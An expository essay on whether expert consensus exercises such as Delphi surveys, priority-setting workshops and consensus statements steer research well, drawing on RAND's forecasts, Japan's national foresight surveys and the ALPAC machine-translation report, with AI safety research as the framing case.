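# Whether expert consensus exercises steer AI safety research well

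## What a consensus exercise is and what it means to steer research well

A consensus exercise is any organised procedure that turns the views of many experts into one shared output, such as a ranking, a list of priorities or a statement. Governments, funders and scientific societies run them when they have to commit money before the evidence is in, as they nearly always do in research. Three kinds are common. In a Delphi survey, anonymous experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In an agenda-setting workshop, invited experts meet to produce a list of research priorities. A consensus statement is a text published as the shared view of its signatories or participants. Any of the three can produce a research agenda, a document that names the problems a field or group should work on.

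AI safety research, which has used all three, is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment researchers try to make a system follow the goals and values its developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other researchers develop ways to monitor deployed systems and step in when they misbehave, which many in the field call control.

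The boundaries between these branches are not sharp. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them afterwards. It notes that the same safeguard, such as an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, can fall under different headings depending on what counts as "the system". This matters when experts rank branches against each other, because a broad label can collect votes that narrower labels would have split.

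### Delphi surveys

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, whose staff first tried it in the early 1950s as a replacement for committees. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, complained that a round-table discussion tends to end in a compromise shaped by whoever has the most authority or the loudest voice, by people's reluctance to abandon opinions they have voiced in public, and by pressure to agree with the majority. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, describes a remedy with three parts: participants do not learn who holds which opinion, the organisers control what feedback the group receives, and a statistic represents the group's view.

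The organisers choose the experts. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), RAND's first large forecasting study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people on six topics. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Later organisers have chosen more deliberately, but not at random. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies and found that 78% picked people for particular characteristics and 29% relied at least partly on participants to refer others. The median panel had 31 members in the first round.

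Organisers also influence the result by drafting the items. Gordon and Helmer first asked one panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that it thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, then reduced the replies to 49 items. Only 22% of the health studies began with open questions. About three quarters began with closed ones, most of them with room for comments. In those studies, a topic the organisers had not thought of could enter only through the comments, and 62% of all the studies do not report how they analysed the free text.

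In an invented example of the rounds, nine experts, A to I, estimate how many years it will take for a laboratory technique to become routine.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 12 | 6 to 20 |
| Round 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 50 | 10 | 8 to 12 |

After the first round, the organisers send everyone the median, 12 years, and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, here 6 to 20 years. Each expert may then revise their answer. Anyone whose new answer falls outside that range has to give a reason, so only experts B and I write a few lines each. The median is now 10 years, and the interquartile range has narrowed from 14 years to four. In a third round the organisers would circulate the two experts' arguments, and in a fourth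 the objections to them.

Expert I has not changed their answer, and the median would still be 10 even if they had answered 500. If Expert I is the only person who has seen why the technique will stall, the published median does not reflect that, and readers learn of the argument only if the organisers print it.

The narrowing alone also doesn't show why the others moved. In a real example that Helmer describes, panelists estimated the year in which a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test. The first estimates ran as late as 2100. After four rounds, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2000. No such machine existed by 1990. Helmer thought the convergence was presumably due to convincing arguments. But he also observed that having to justify an extreme answer led people without strong convictions to drift towards the median, which is different from being convinced.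 Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports a small RAND experiment in which feedback increased agreement but left accuracy unchanged.

When panellists give ratings rather than dates or quantities, organisers usually declare consensus once a set share of the panel agrees. In the health studies the usual cut-off is 70, 75 or 80%. The same cut-off can mean different things, because organisers differ over whether only the top point on the scale counts as agreement or the neighbouring points do too. Schifano and Niederberger cite one comparison in which a 75% cut-off gave the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale. In 61% of the studies they reviewed, it is unclear whether the organisers defined consensus before or after seeing the answers.

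Dissent can disappear from a Delphi in several ways. The organisers may drop the item that panellists disagree on. When 39 of Gordon and Helmer's 49 breakthroughs failed to reach a reasonable consensus, they chose 17 for further rounds at their own discretion, and reworded some where they suspected that the wording had caused the split. The dissenter may also leave. Among panels that did not grow between rounds, the final panel was on average 19% smaller than the first, and Schifano and Niederberger repeat the suspicion that people with minority opinions quit more readily, which would inflate the final agreement. Nobody seems to have measured this well. Attrition itself is common. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline on how to report consensus methods in biomedicine, was itself developed through a Delphi, in which 51 of the 72 recruits completed the third round.

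It is better to report disagreement as a useful result, and the method's founders partly recognized this. Helmer noticed that opinions sometimes gathered around two values, as if two schools had formed, and thought the exercise was useful even then because it laid out the reasoning on each side. According to *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, researchers have gone further in recent years by reporting clusters of divergent opinion as findings, partly for fear of creating an artificial consensus.

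### Agenda-setting workshops

In a workshop, unlike in a Delphi exercise, the participants meet. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes a series of workshops in conservation and agriculture, and one on global biodiversity shows how they work. Its 44 participants came from government bodies, campaigning and conservation organisations, and universities. They first canvassed their professional networks, and 761 people contributed to a pool of 2,291 questions. Before the meeting, participants voted for the questions worth keeping in the themes they knew, and 1,655 received at least one vote. On the first day, small groups, one for each theme, cut these to 258. On the second day, three groups each chose 30 questions and ten reserves. The full meeting removed eight of the 90 chosen questions, then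 voted on the reserves to select the 18 needed for a final list of 100.

Whoever designs the vote has considerable influence over the result. In an earlier British exercise, only policymakers voted, while academics helped with wording and pointed out which questions science had already answered. The policymakers voted by sticking gold and silver stars on posters in full view of each other. Later organisers reintroduced precautions from the Delphi method. They moved the first vote to private scoring before the meeting, and in one exercise they asked whoever had proposed an issue to keep quiet until two others had spoken.

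Participants could reinstate a question that an earlier round had rejected; otherwise, a question favoured by only a minority was lost. Sutherland and colleagues found that broad questions attract support from more people and that groups tend to merge and widen questions, although the broader versions are likely to interest researchers and policymakers less. To counter this, they asked whether one research team could plausibly answer each question. In the British exercise they also refused to rank the final list, because they expected ranking to increase the pressure towards breadth. They acknowledge that any such list depends on who took part.

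*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* describes a consensus exercise used in medicine, the Priority Setting Partnership. Patients, carers and clinicians first vote online, usually over one or two months, to narrow a list of open questions about treatment to a shortlist of up to 30. At a meeting, small groups with changing membership then rank the shortlist in up to three rounds, facilitators add up the scores, and the whole group agrees on a top ten.

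### Consensus statements

Some consensus exercises produce a written statement, and much depends on who drafts it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a long series of consensus conferences on disputed medical questions and kept the roles of drafter and advocate separate. A planning committee of officials and outside specialists met for two days to set the scope and four to six key questions. An NIH office and the institute that had proposed the topic then made the final choice of panellists, who could have no financial interest in it. The National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* traces the format to courts, scientific meetings and town meetings. Invited experts presented evidence for a day and a half, with open discussion, and the panel wrote its draft that afternoon and evening. The audience commented the next morning, and the panel settled the final text the same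 day. NIH statements routinely included recommendations for future research.

A statement on AI safety can come about differently. For the Singapore Consensus, a committee of eight prominent researchers and officials of research institutions drafted a text from existing agendas, and more than 100 conference participants commented on it over several rounds.

In either format, the drafters combine views by finding wording that everyone, or nearly everyone, can accept, rather than by calculating a median or percentage. They can cover a disagreement with a vague phrase, or omit it because the text is meant to contain only common ground. Someone who reads only the final version can't tell whether everyone strongly supported a point or just didn't object to it.

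### Agreement about facts, problems and allocation

Experts can agree about facts, such as how often a treatment fails or when a machine will pass a test. They can also agree about which problems matter, or about where the next researcher or dollar should go. Steering a field requires this last kind of agreement. Readers may mistake one kind of agreement for another when they interpret an exercise's results.

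In RAND's first Delphi, experts came much closer to agreeing on a numerical estimate than on a choice of targets. Seven experts had to select the best set of industrial targets for a bombing campaign and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. Brown reports that the highest estimate of the number of bombs was at first about 100 times the lowest, but only about three times the lowest by the fifth questionnaire. The seven lists of targets stayed quite distinct, with only the steel industry in common.

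Brown also describes a 1966 study of American education in which a panel judged nearly a hundred proposed innovations and, in the last round, divided an imaginary five-year budget of ten billion dollars among them. The panellists were well informed and used to making decisions, but they still found the choices difficult. Under a fixed budget, they could give more money to one proposal only by giving less to others, a trade-off that raters don't face when they judge proposals one at a time.

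The first two kinds of agreement do not settle the third, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a panel agrees on all the facts about two problems, and agrees that solving the first would be worth 100 units of benefit and solving the second 40. Four hundred people already work on the first problem and ten on the second. The value of one more researcher is the benefit of a solution multiplied by how much that researcher raises the chance of finding one. An extra person might raise the chance of solving the first problem by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth 0.01 units. On the second problem, where obvious experiments have not yet been done, an extra person might raise the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 0.04 units. The next researcher should therefore work on the second problem, even though everyone on the panel agrees that the first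 matters more.

The result reverses if the small problem has only ten people because it is hopeless. If an eleventh person would raise the chance of success by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain falls to 0.004 units, and adding someone to the large problem does more good. The comparison depends on the effect of one more person, which asking about importance does not measure. Asking about tractability helps somewhat, but a problem can be tractable and already well staffed. Two experts might agree on all the other facts and values in the example and still differ tenfold in their estimates of that effect.

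### Four measures of good steering

An exercise steers research well if the field learns more of what matters than it would have without the exercise. No one can observe this directly, so it helps to break it into four measures, each with a different weakness.

Uptake is the extent to which money and researchers moved towards what an agenda recommended. It is harder to measure than it looks, because people move for many reasons, and a panel of leading researchers will tend to recommend what leading researchers were about to do anyway. Applicants also learn to describe their existing work in the language of the latest agenda, which is easier when the priority is broad. Organisers can mostly count only attention. Sutherland and colleagues reported that their British list was the most downloaded paper ever from any British Ecological Society journal, and that a government marine science strategy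 acknowledged drawing on it. They still called it premature to assess the list's effect on specific research and policy, which seems right, and they distinguished changing how policymakers think from directly changing what they do.

The hit rate is the share of recommended directions that later proved productive. It is hard to interpret because recommended work gets funded, and funded work produces results. Suppose a panel picks ten directions out of thirty, a funder supports only those ten, and a decade later seven have yielded something useful. Picking ten at random would be expected to give the same 70% hit rate if about seven in ten of all thirty would have been useful with the same funding. To find out whether the panel chose better than chance, someone has to fund some of the rejected twenty. People can also disagree about what counts as "productive", since a direction can produce papers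 for years without bringing its problem any closer to a solution, and the people best placed to judge are often those who built their careers on it.

A miss is a direction that later proved important but that the agenda left out or ranked low. Misses are visible only when somebody pursued the work anyway, with other money or in spare time. A good idea that was abandoned for lack of funds leaves no papers to find, so any count of misses is a minimum. The count also combines two failures that need different remedies. Sometimes the panel considered a direction and rejected it, and sometimes nobody thought of it. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the second failure, writing that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". The first can leave evidence if the organisers keep the rejected proposals. For example, a later critic could check the 2,191 biodiversity questions that fell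 short of the final hundred to see what that workshop considered and rejected.

The counterfactual is what would have been researched and found without the exercise. The other three measures mean little without it. An agenda that only described what the field was already doing could score well on uptake and hits without changing anything. Another could move hundreds of people into work that succeeds and still do harm if the work they left would have succeeded more. Gordon and Helmer listed among the objections to their own method that forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A research agenda is more exposed to this than most forecasts because its readers include people who decide what to fund, and some of them will supply the money and students that make a direction succeed if they are told it is promising.

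Experiments could help estimate what research would have happened without a consensus exercise. A funder might support a random sample of the directions just above and just below a panel's cut-off, and compare them ten years later. Without an experiment, one can compare an old agenda's recommendations with what later turned out to matter, and check which successful lines of research were already growing before the agenda appeared. The dates can rule out some claims of influence, but they are much weaker evidence of what the people who followed the agenda would otherwise have worked on.

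## How well Delphi surveys have identified what would matter

Delphi surveys are easier to check than most consensus exercises because the panel often gives a date or a number. Researchers have tested the procedure on questions whose answers they already knew, and have checked old forecasts decades later. Neither check directly measures whether a panel chose good research directions, since a development can arrive on time and matter little. But a panel that can't tell which technologies will work is poorly placed to judge which deserve research money, so the forecasting record is a reasonable place to start.

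### RAND's experiments on questions with known answers

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments that RAND ran in 1968 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to about 350 questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. In Brown's earlier RAND experiment, feedback had increased agreement but not accuracy.

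Part of the benefit of asking a group comes before any feedback. The group's median is no farther from the truth than at least half of the members' answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far off, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below. Someone who can't tell good experts from bad is therefore at least as well off using the median as picking a member at random. In Dalkey's data, the average error kept falling as groups grew to 29 members, the largest size he tested.

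The students seem to have converged partly because they learned something and partly because they conformed. How far a student moved between the first and second rounds depended on how far they started from both the group's median and the true answer. If the students had merely drifted towards the majority, their distance from the true answer should have made no difference. Taken with the gain in accuracy, this suggests that students who knew something tended to keep their answers while those who were guessing moved.

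It is less clear that the result carries over to forecasting. Pooling helps with almanac questions because several people may each partly know the answer. Dalkey divided the material used in decisions into knowledge, opinion and speculation, and placed long-range forecasting "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse". Ranking research priorities is partly a value judgement, and he thought value judgements tended to lie even closer to speculation. His experiments dealt only with facts.

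### The 1964 forecast

Gordon and Helmer assembled six panels for RAND's 1964 forecast. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, with 14 or 15 replies per panel in a typical round. They then used the median forecast dates to describe the world in 1984 and in 2000.

Some of the experts' predictions came true. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND, credits them with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraception, automatic translation and the loss of some jobs to robots. They also expected central data stores that many people could search. Not all of these required much foresight. The contraceptive pill, for example, had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

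The failures are at least as striking. The panels expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars and general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Their median dates were 1986 for controlled fusion power and 1990 for limited control of regional weather. The population panel forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few. It had departed from a simple extrapolation of past growth in the wrong direction. The automation panel's final list of 25 developments includes household robots and automated voting but not the personal computer.

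The space panel shows how experts can agree closely for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. For events due within 15 years, the middle half of its answers covered a remarkably narrow range, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to follow. The specialists knew the engineering plans well, but the later steps depended on politicians continuing to fund them, and knowledge of rockets gave no special insight into whether they would.

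A panel's final median can look like settled opinion even when it has moved a long way between rounds. In Gordon and Helmer's survey, the first median date for drugs that control personality was 2050. They reworded the item, and the median fell to 2000. In the last round they reworded it again and circulated the majority view along with a minority's reasons for doubting it, and the median fell to 1983. Over the same rounds, the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. The panel's membership also changed slightly. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that sharper wording explained the early narrowing, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

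### Sackman's critique and the argument over convergence

Ten years later RAND published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force that attacked RAND's own method. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies against the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, and no consistent definition of an expert. He also cited considerable evidence that laypeople's answers are often indistinguishable from experts'. He considered convergence between rounds "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its validity.

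Dalkey's results rebut part of the charge about convergence, since his students moved towards the right answer and not just towards each other. They don't rebut Sackman's broader complaint that forecasts remain suspect unless someone ties the questions to outcomes that others can verify. That complaint was hard to answer in 1974, when most of the dates in the 1964 forecast were still in the future.

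Sackman's own case also had gaps. He wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with rival methods. That comparison matters because Gordon and Helmer had argued that long-range planners rely on expert intuition anyway, and that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of collecting it. To defeat that argument, a critic has to show that another method does better. But the argument is only a reason to prefer a Delphi to an unstructured committee, not a reason to trust the Delphi's results.

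A much larger body of evidence on convergence comes from Japan's national Delphi surveys, run by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). In 2014, 4,309 experts answered the first round of the tenth survey, and 1,933 of them answered the second after seeing the first round's results. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the answers that the same people gave in each round. Respondents left 96% of their answers about a topic's importance unchanged, but changed 18% of their answers about the year in which a technology would come into use. They moved these dates towards the most common answer nearly three times as often as away from it.

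This looks more like deference than Dalkey's experiment did. A tally shows unsure respondents what their colleagues think, but not which colleagues have good reasons. Deferring may still have improved the forecasts, because experts are often too optimistic about dates, and when a topic's median date changed, it usually moved later. Checking this requires comparing the forecasts with the eventual outcomes.

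In the same comparison, people who dropped out after the first round had answered differently from those who stayed, and overall this difference was larger than the one between the two rounds' published results. Who stays on the panel may therefore affect the results more than feedback does. The long dispute over convergence is mainly about estimates of dates. Almost nobody in the comparison revised their view of importance, so a Delphi that asks experts what matters may yield little more than an ordinary poll, at least when participants see totals but not arguments.

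### Japan's national surveys

Japan also has the longest record of outcomes. Its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971. Germany and Britain had recently begun similar surveys when Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) wrote *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, and by 2022 there were enough for *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*. But *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that only Japan has kept up an unbroken series of this kind, and describes how NISTEP assessed Japan's first five surveys.

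Each survey gave experts a list of topics, which were short statements of something that might happen within about 30 years, such as the development of a vaccine against HIV. The experts rated each topic's importance and estimated when it would happen. The list grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992. In 2009, twelve expert panels classed each old topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. A topic counted as partly realised if some of its contents had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others. On that basis, about 70% of the topics had been fully or partly realised.

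Separating full from partial realisation changes the impression considerably. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Technology, a Japanese research organisation, gives the verdicts reached about 20 years after each survey. The last column of the table below gives the share of topics that the experts had expected relatively soon.

| Survey | Topics | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected relatively soon |
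|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

When each survey is weighted by its number of topics, about 18% of topics had been fully realised after some 20 years and another 53% partly realised. If both groups count as successes, about three quarters of the successes were only partial.

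The lists of topics changed too much between surveys for the fall in full realisation, from 28% to 10%, to show that the experts were getting worse. The experts expected nearly a quarter of the first survey's topics to happen relatively soon, but hardly any of the fifth's. Topics about the widespread use of a technology also rose from 19% of the first list to 27% of the fifth. The Institute for Future Technology notes that these are hard to judge, because use depends on social conditions, and that they often end up as "partly realised". Both changes would lower the share of fully realised topics even if the experts' foresight had stayed the same. Yokoo reports that more topics become fully realised as time passes, but that the unrealised 30% hardly shrinks.

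A later evaluation used a more careful method and reached a similar total. It covered 1,596 topics, comprising those of the sixth and seventh surveys, from 1997 and 2001, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised. According to the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), its staff first looked for documentary evidence such as press releases and news reports. They then put the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts and had specialists with forecasting experience review the verdicts. About 70% of the topics were judged fully or partly realised. NISTEP published the evaluation in 2023 as Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. The search for evidence makes it harder to dismiss the figure as the result of panels judging their predecessors leniently, but the figure still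 includes partial realisation, which is a generous category.

### What the 70% shows

The fifth survey shows how easily a topic can count as partly realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics that came about more than five years earlier than the experts had forecast, but the 2009 panels had classed all of them as only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts of 1992 had expected in 2017. Another was an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion. Almost any progress on such topics could count as partial realisation, and it's hard to imagine two decades of research producing none.

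The more serious problem is that there is nothing to compare the 70% with. The organisers listed developments that seemed worth asking about over a 30-year horizon, and such a list will do fairly well whoever compiles it. A fair test would also score a list from laypeople or trend extrapolators, or the topics the organisers considered and dropped. Sackman's point about laypeople makes the comparison with them especially relevant. In the organisers' favour, Yokoo notes that they sometimes included rival technologies that could not all succeed, and some deliberately ambitious topics, which lowers the score that even a perfect panel could get. But the total ranged from 64% for the first survey to 84% for the second, which used the same method six years later. A difference that large probably reflects the choice and wording of topics more than any change in foresight.

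NISTEP also did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often unclear in which year something was realised. Topics repeated across surveys give some idea of what such a comparison would find. In 1977 the experts expected techniques for preventing the spread of cancer cells by 1993. The 1982 survey listed the topic under two fields, with forecasts of 1999 and 2003. The forecasts moved to 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and to 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, in 2009, the experts expected a drug for this purpose by 2023. For three decades, the forecasts put the goal about 15 to 20 years away. The five surveys are also not independent tests, because a repeated topic can count several times, whether it fails or succeeds.

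In the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels attributed about 30% of the unrealised topics to the arrival of an alternative technology. The experts had often picked a sensible goal but the wrong way of reaching it, which matters a good deal to a research funder. In 1987 and 1992, they considered large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that would convert more than 20% of the light they received. These never arrived, and when the topic returned in 2009 it no longer specified the material. A funder who took the earlier topic literally would have backed only amorphous silicon, when several materials could have served the same goal. The best forecasts in the series also described functions rather than particular technologies. Every survey from 1971 on included services that people now get through the internet, such as booking travel or searching a distant library, although none of the topics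 named the internet.

A funder would probably care less about dates than about the importance ratings, which were somewhat informative. Across all five surveys, the average importance index was 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones, according to the Institute for Future Technology. Yokoo adds that topics that failed for lack of demand had tended to receive lower ratings from the start. But the gap is only four to six points, and some of it may exist because topics that experts rated as important received more funding. Realisation is also a poor measure of importance, because a minor technology that works counts as much as a major one.

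### Breakthroughs and minority opinions

The sixth survey asked when it would become possible to clone livestock from a somatic cell, which is any body cell other than an egg or sperm. The experts' median answer was 2015. Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, was already alive when they replied, and her existence was announced just afterwards, in February 1997. The experts of 1971 had come closer, expecting a way to produce genetically uniform laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000.

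Cloning had been on the lists for a quarter of a century, but the experts misjudged how near it was. For a funder, that can have the same effect as leaving the topic out, because a topic expected to be 18 years away looks like one that can wait. Yokoo calls this a typical case of a weakness in the method: a median may fail to reflect "the prescient opinions of the minority". That is plausible, although the example alone doesn't show that anyone on the panel had foreseen the result.

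Superconductors provide better evidence. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but those known before 1986 did so only at extremely low temperatures. That year researchers discovered a class that worked at much higher temperatures. Yokoo and Koshiba report that a few months earlier, some respondents to a NISTEP survey had written comments suggesting that an early breakthrough was possible. The summary of majority opinion could not convey these comments. Hindsight makes this case look clearer than it was, because thousands of comments will include many hints of breakthroughs that never came, and Yokoo and Koshiba don't say how anyone could have picked out the right one in advance.

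The errors varied by field. In the fifth survey, the experts forecast that 46 life-science topics would come about after 2010. The panels judged that 29 of them had already done so, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where experts had also put many topics far in the future, only one or two had arrived early. Yokoo's explanation is that sudden breakthroughs are more likely in the life sciences, and Delphi surveys are generally bad at predicting them. If so, a consensus about timing is least reliable in fields where one discovery can lead to many others.

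NISTEP changed its method for the tenth survey. It based its main analysis on the first round, before feedback could narrow the range of answers, and treated the spread of opinion as information about what might be possible. It also recruited through more than 100 academic societies and let people choose narrow subfields, so that more answers would come from specialists. Yokoo and Koshiba still thought a second round could be useful for emerging topics, where few people know enough to answer with confidence.

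### Artificial intelligence in the surveys

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, NISTEP researchers reviewed how the surveys had covered artificial intelligence. In *Trends in science and technology forecasting from a Delphi survey search on generative AI and artificial intelligence* (title translated from Japanese), Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched about 10,000 survey topics and found 122 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

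| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics naming AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The counts rise and fall with booms in AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa date the second boom from about 1980 and the third from about 2010. The ninth survey, published in 2010 as the third boom was beginning, included no topic that named AI. Some topics about intelligent machines may have used other words, and a keyword count can't show whether anyone foresaw systems that write fluent text. But the counts do suggest that the people who compile such lists follow current interest in a field rather than anticipate it.

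The importance scores in the same study give a better view of the experts' priorities. The 2019 survey, three years before ChatGPT, included topics quite close to what chatbots now do, but the experts rated them below others. AI that drafts legal documents scored 72 for importance and a system that takes over secretarial work scored 73, while robots to relieve farm labour shortages scored 89 and diagnostic devices that quickly identify diseased tissue scored 86. About a quarter of all the AI topics across the surveys scored 80 or more. The experts also treated the chatbot-like applications as separate tools, but a single kind of model turned out to do many of those jobs.

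### Whether policymakers used the results

Kondo and Hiromatsu described the Japanese survey as a basic tool for planning the country's research policy. Its influence is harder to establish. Researchers have tried to trace it through the people who read the results, the people who produced them, and the policies that followed.

Before starting its seventh survey, NISTEP asked readers of the sixth how they had used it (Okamoto and Kuwahara, 2000, *The Results of the User Survey on "The 6th Technology Forecast Survey"*). Such surveys tend to overstate influence because people who found a report useful are more likely to answer questions about it. For *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) instead interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007. These experts knew the process well, but they saw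 the policy decisions mostly from outside and had some reason to hope that their work had influenced policy.

Kishimoto, Yokoo and colleagues (2016) used successive official white papers on science and technology to trace government measures on highly rated topics. This method doesn't rely on anyone's memory or goodwill. But if a later government measure matched a highly rated topic, that would not show that the survey caused the measure, since ministry officials and survey respondents may have reached the same view independently.

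## What expert committees and priority-setting meetings did in other sciences

Japan's surveys covered so many topics, and so few people had to act on the results, that the surveys' influence on spending is hard to trace. The influence of a committee that advises one funder on a single field is easier to trace, because we can compare its recommendations with what the funder then paid for.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

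By 1963, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had supported research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. None of the six members who stayed to the end was working on machine translation at the time. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two had worked on it earlier and become disillusioned, and that the committee also heard from researchers still in the field.

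ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible grounds for supporting research on machine translation. The research might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it might promise cheaper or better translation soon. The committee concluded that the agencies had mainly wanted the practical benefit, so it compared the machines with the human translators the government could already hire.

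Machine translation compared badly with human translation, partly because human translation was cheap and plentiful. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Its translations cost $16 per 1,000 English words, and it guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine system, whose output human editors had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days for an average document. In a test with physics texts, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Those who read corrected output were 11% slower, and their comprehension was 13% lower.

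Critics found faults in this evidence. Titus (1967) objected that the newest Air Force material in the comparison dated from November 1964, two years before the report came out. Hutchins points out that the committee printed output from general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, beside more readable sentences from a 1954 demonstration. That demonstration could handle only a small, selected set of sentences. He also describes the committee's trial in which translators edited machine output. Eight translators found this harder than ordinary translation, six found it about the same and eight found it easier, but the main report quoted at length from one who found it no quicker. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, adds that scientists at two nuclear research organisations, Oak Ridge and Euratom, chose machine translation when human translation was also available.

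These objections show that some readers found rough translations useful, but not that the systems were good value in 1966 or were about to improve.

The committee's nine formal recommendations covered evaluating translations, speeding up human translators and giving them better tools, such as computer-made glossaries. It also thought basic research should continue "in the name of science", though not in the hope of practical translation. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, relayed a fear that funders would take it as a reason to stop supporting computational linguistics, the broader use of computers to study language. Pierce therefore added a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field, divided among four or five centres.

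Funders seem to have followed the negative advice much more closely than the positive. Jonathan Slocum, who took over the University of Texas translation project in 1979, writes in *Later Years* that funding disappeared almost everywhere for developing translation systems and shrank for language processing in general. He was describing events from before his time in the field, but Lehmann similarly reports in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the NSF gave machine translation no further attention until 1985.

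The report did not cause the whole decline. Hutchins lists projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard that had ended by 1964, and the large project at Georgetown University had received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects. The report probably made it much harder for the field to recover. Slocum remembers two audience members screaming at him for the whole question period when he presented his first paper on machine translation at a conference in 1980.

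#### A dead end or a promising field?

Troike thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified but the cut was timely, because the existing programmes had already done most of what was possible with the computers and linguistics of the day. By 1976 he believed both had advanced enough for a new attempt. Hutchins thinks the committee was right to be sceptical about quality. His main criticism is that it considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, and ignored those of commerce and industry. Work continued in Europe and Japan, and the United States fell behind.

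The method that eventually transformed the field came from elsewhere. IBM began research on speech recognition in the early 1970s, partly because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. In 1987 the same group turned to translation. As Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, explains, they treated a French sentence F as a garbled version of an English one, and looked for the English sentence E that makes the following product as large as possible:

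P(F | E) × P(E)

The first term is the probability that a translator would turn the English sentence into the French one, which favours accuracy. The second is the probability that someone would produce the English sentence at all, which favours fluent English. The group estimated both from large amounts of text, without having to write rules of grammar. The text included the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.

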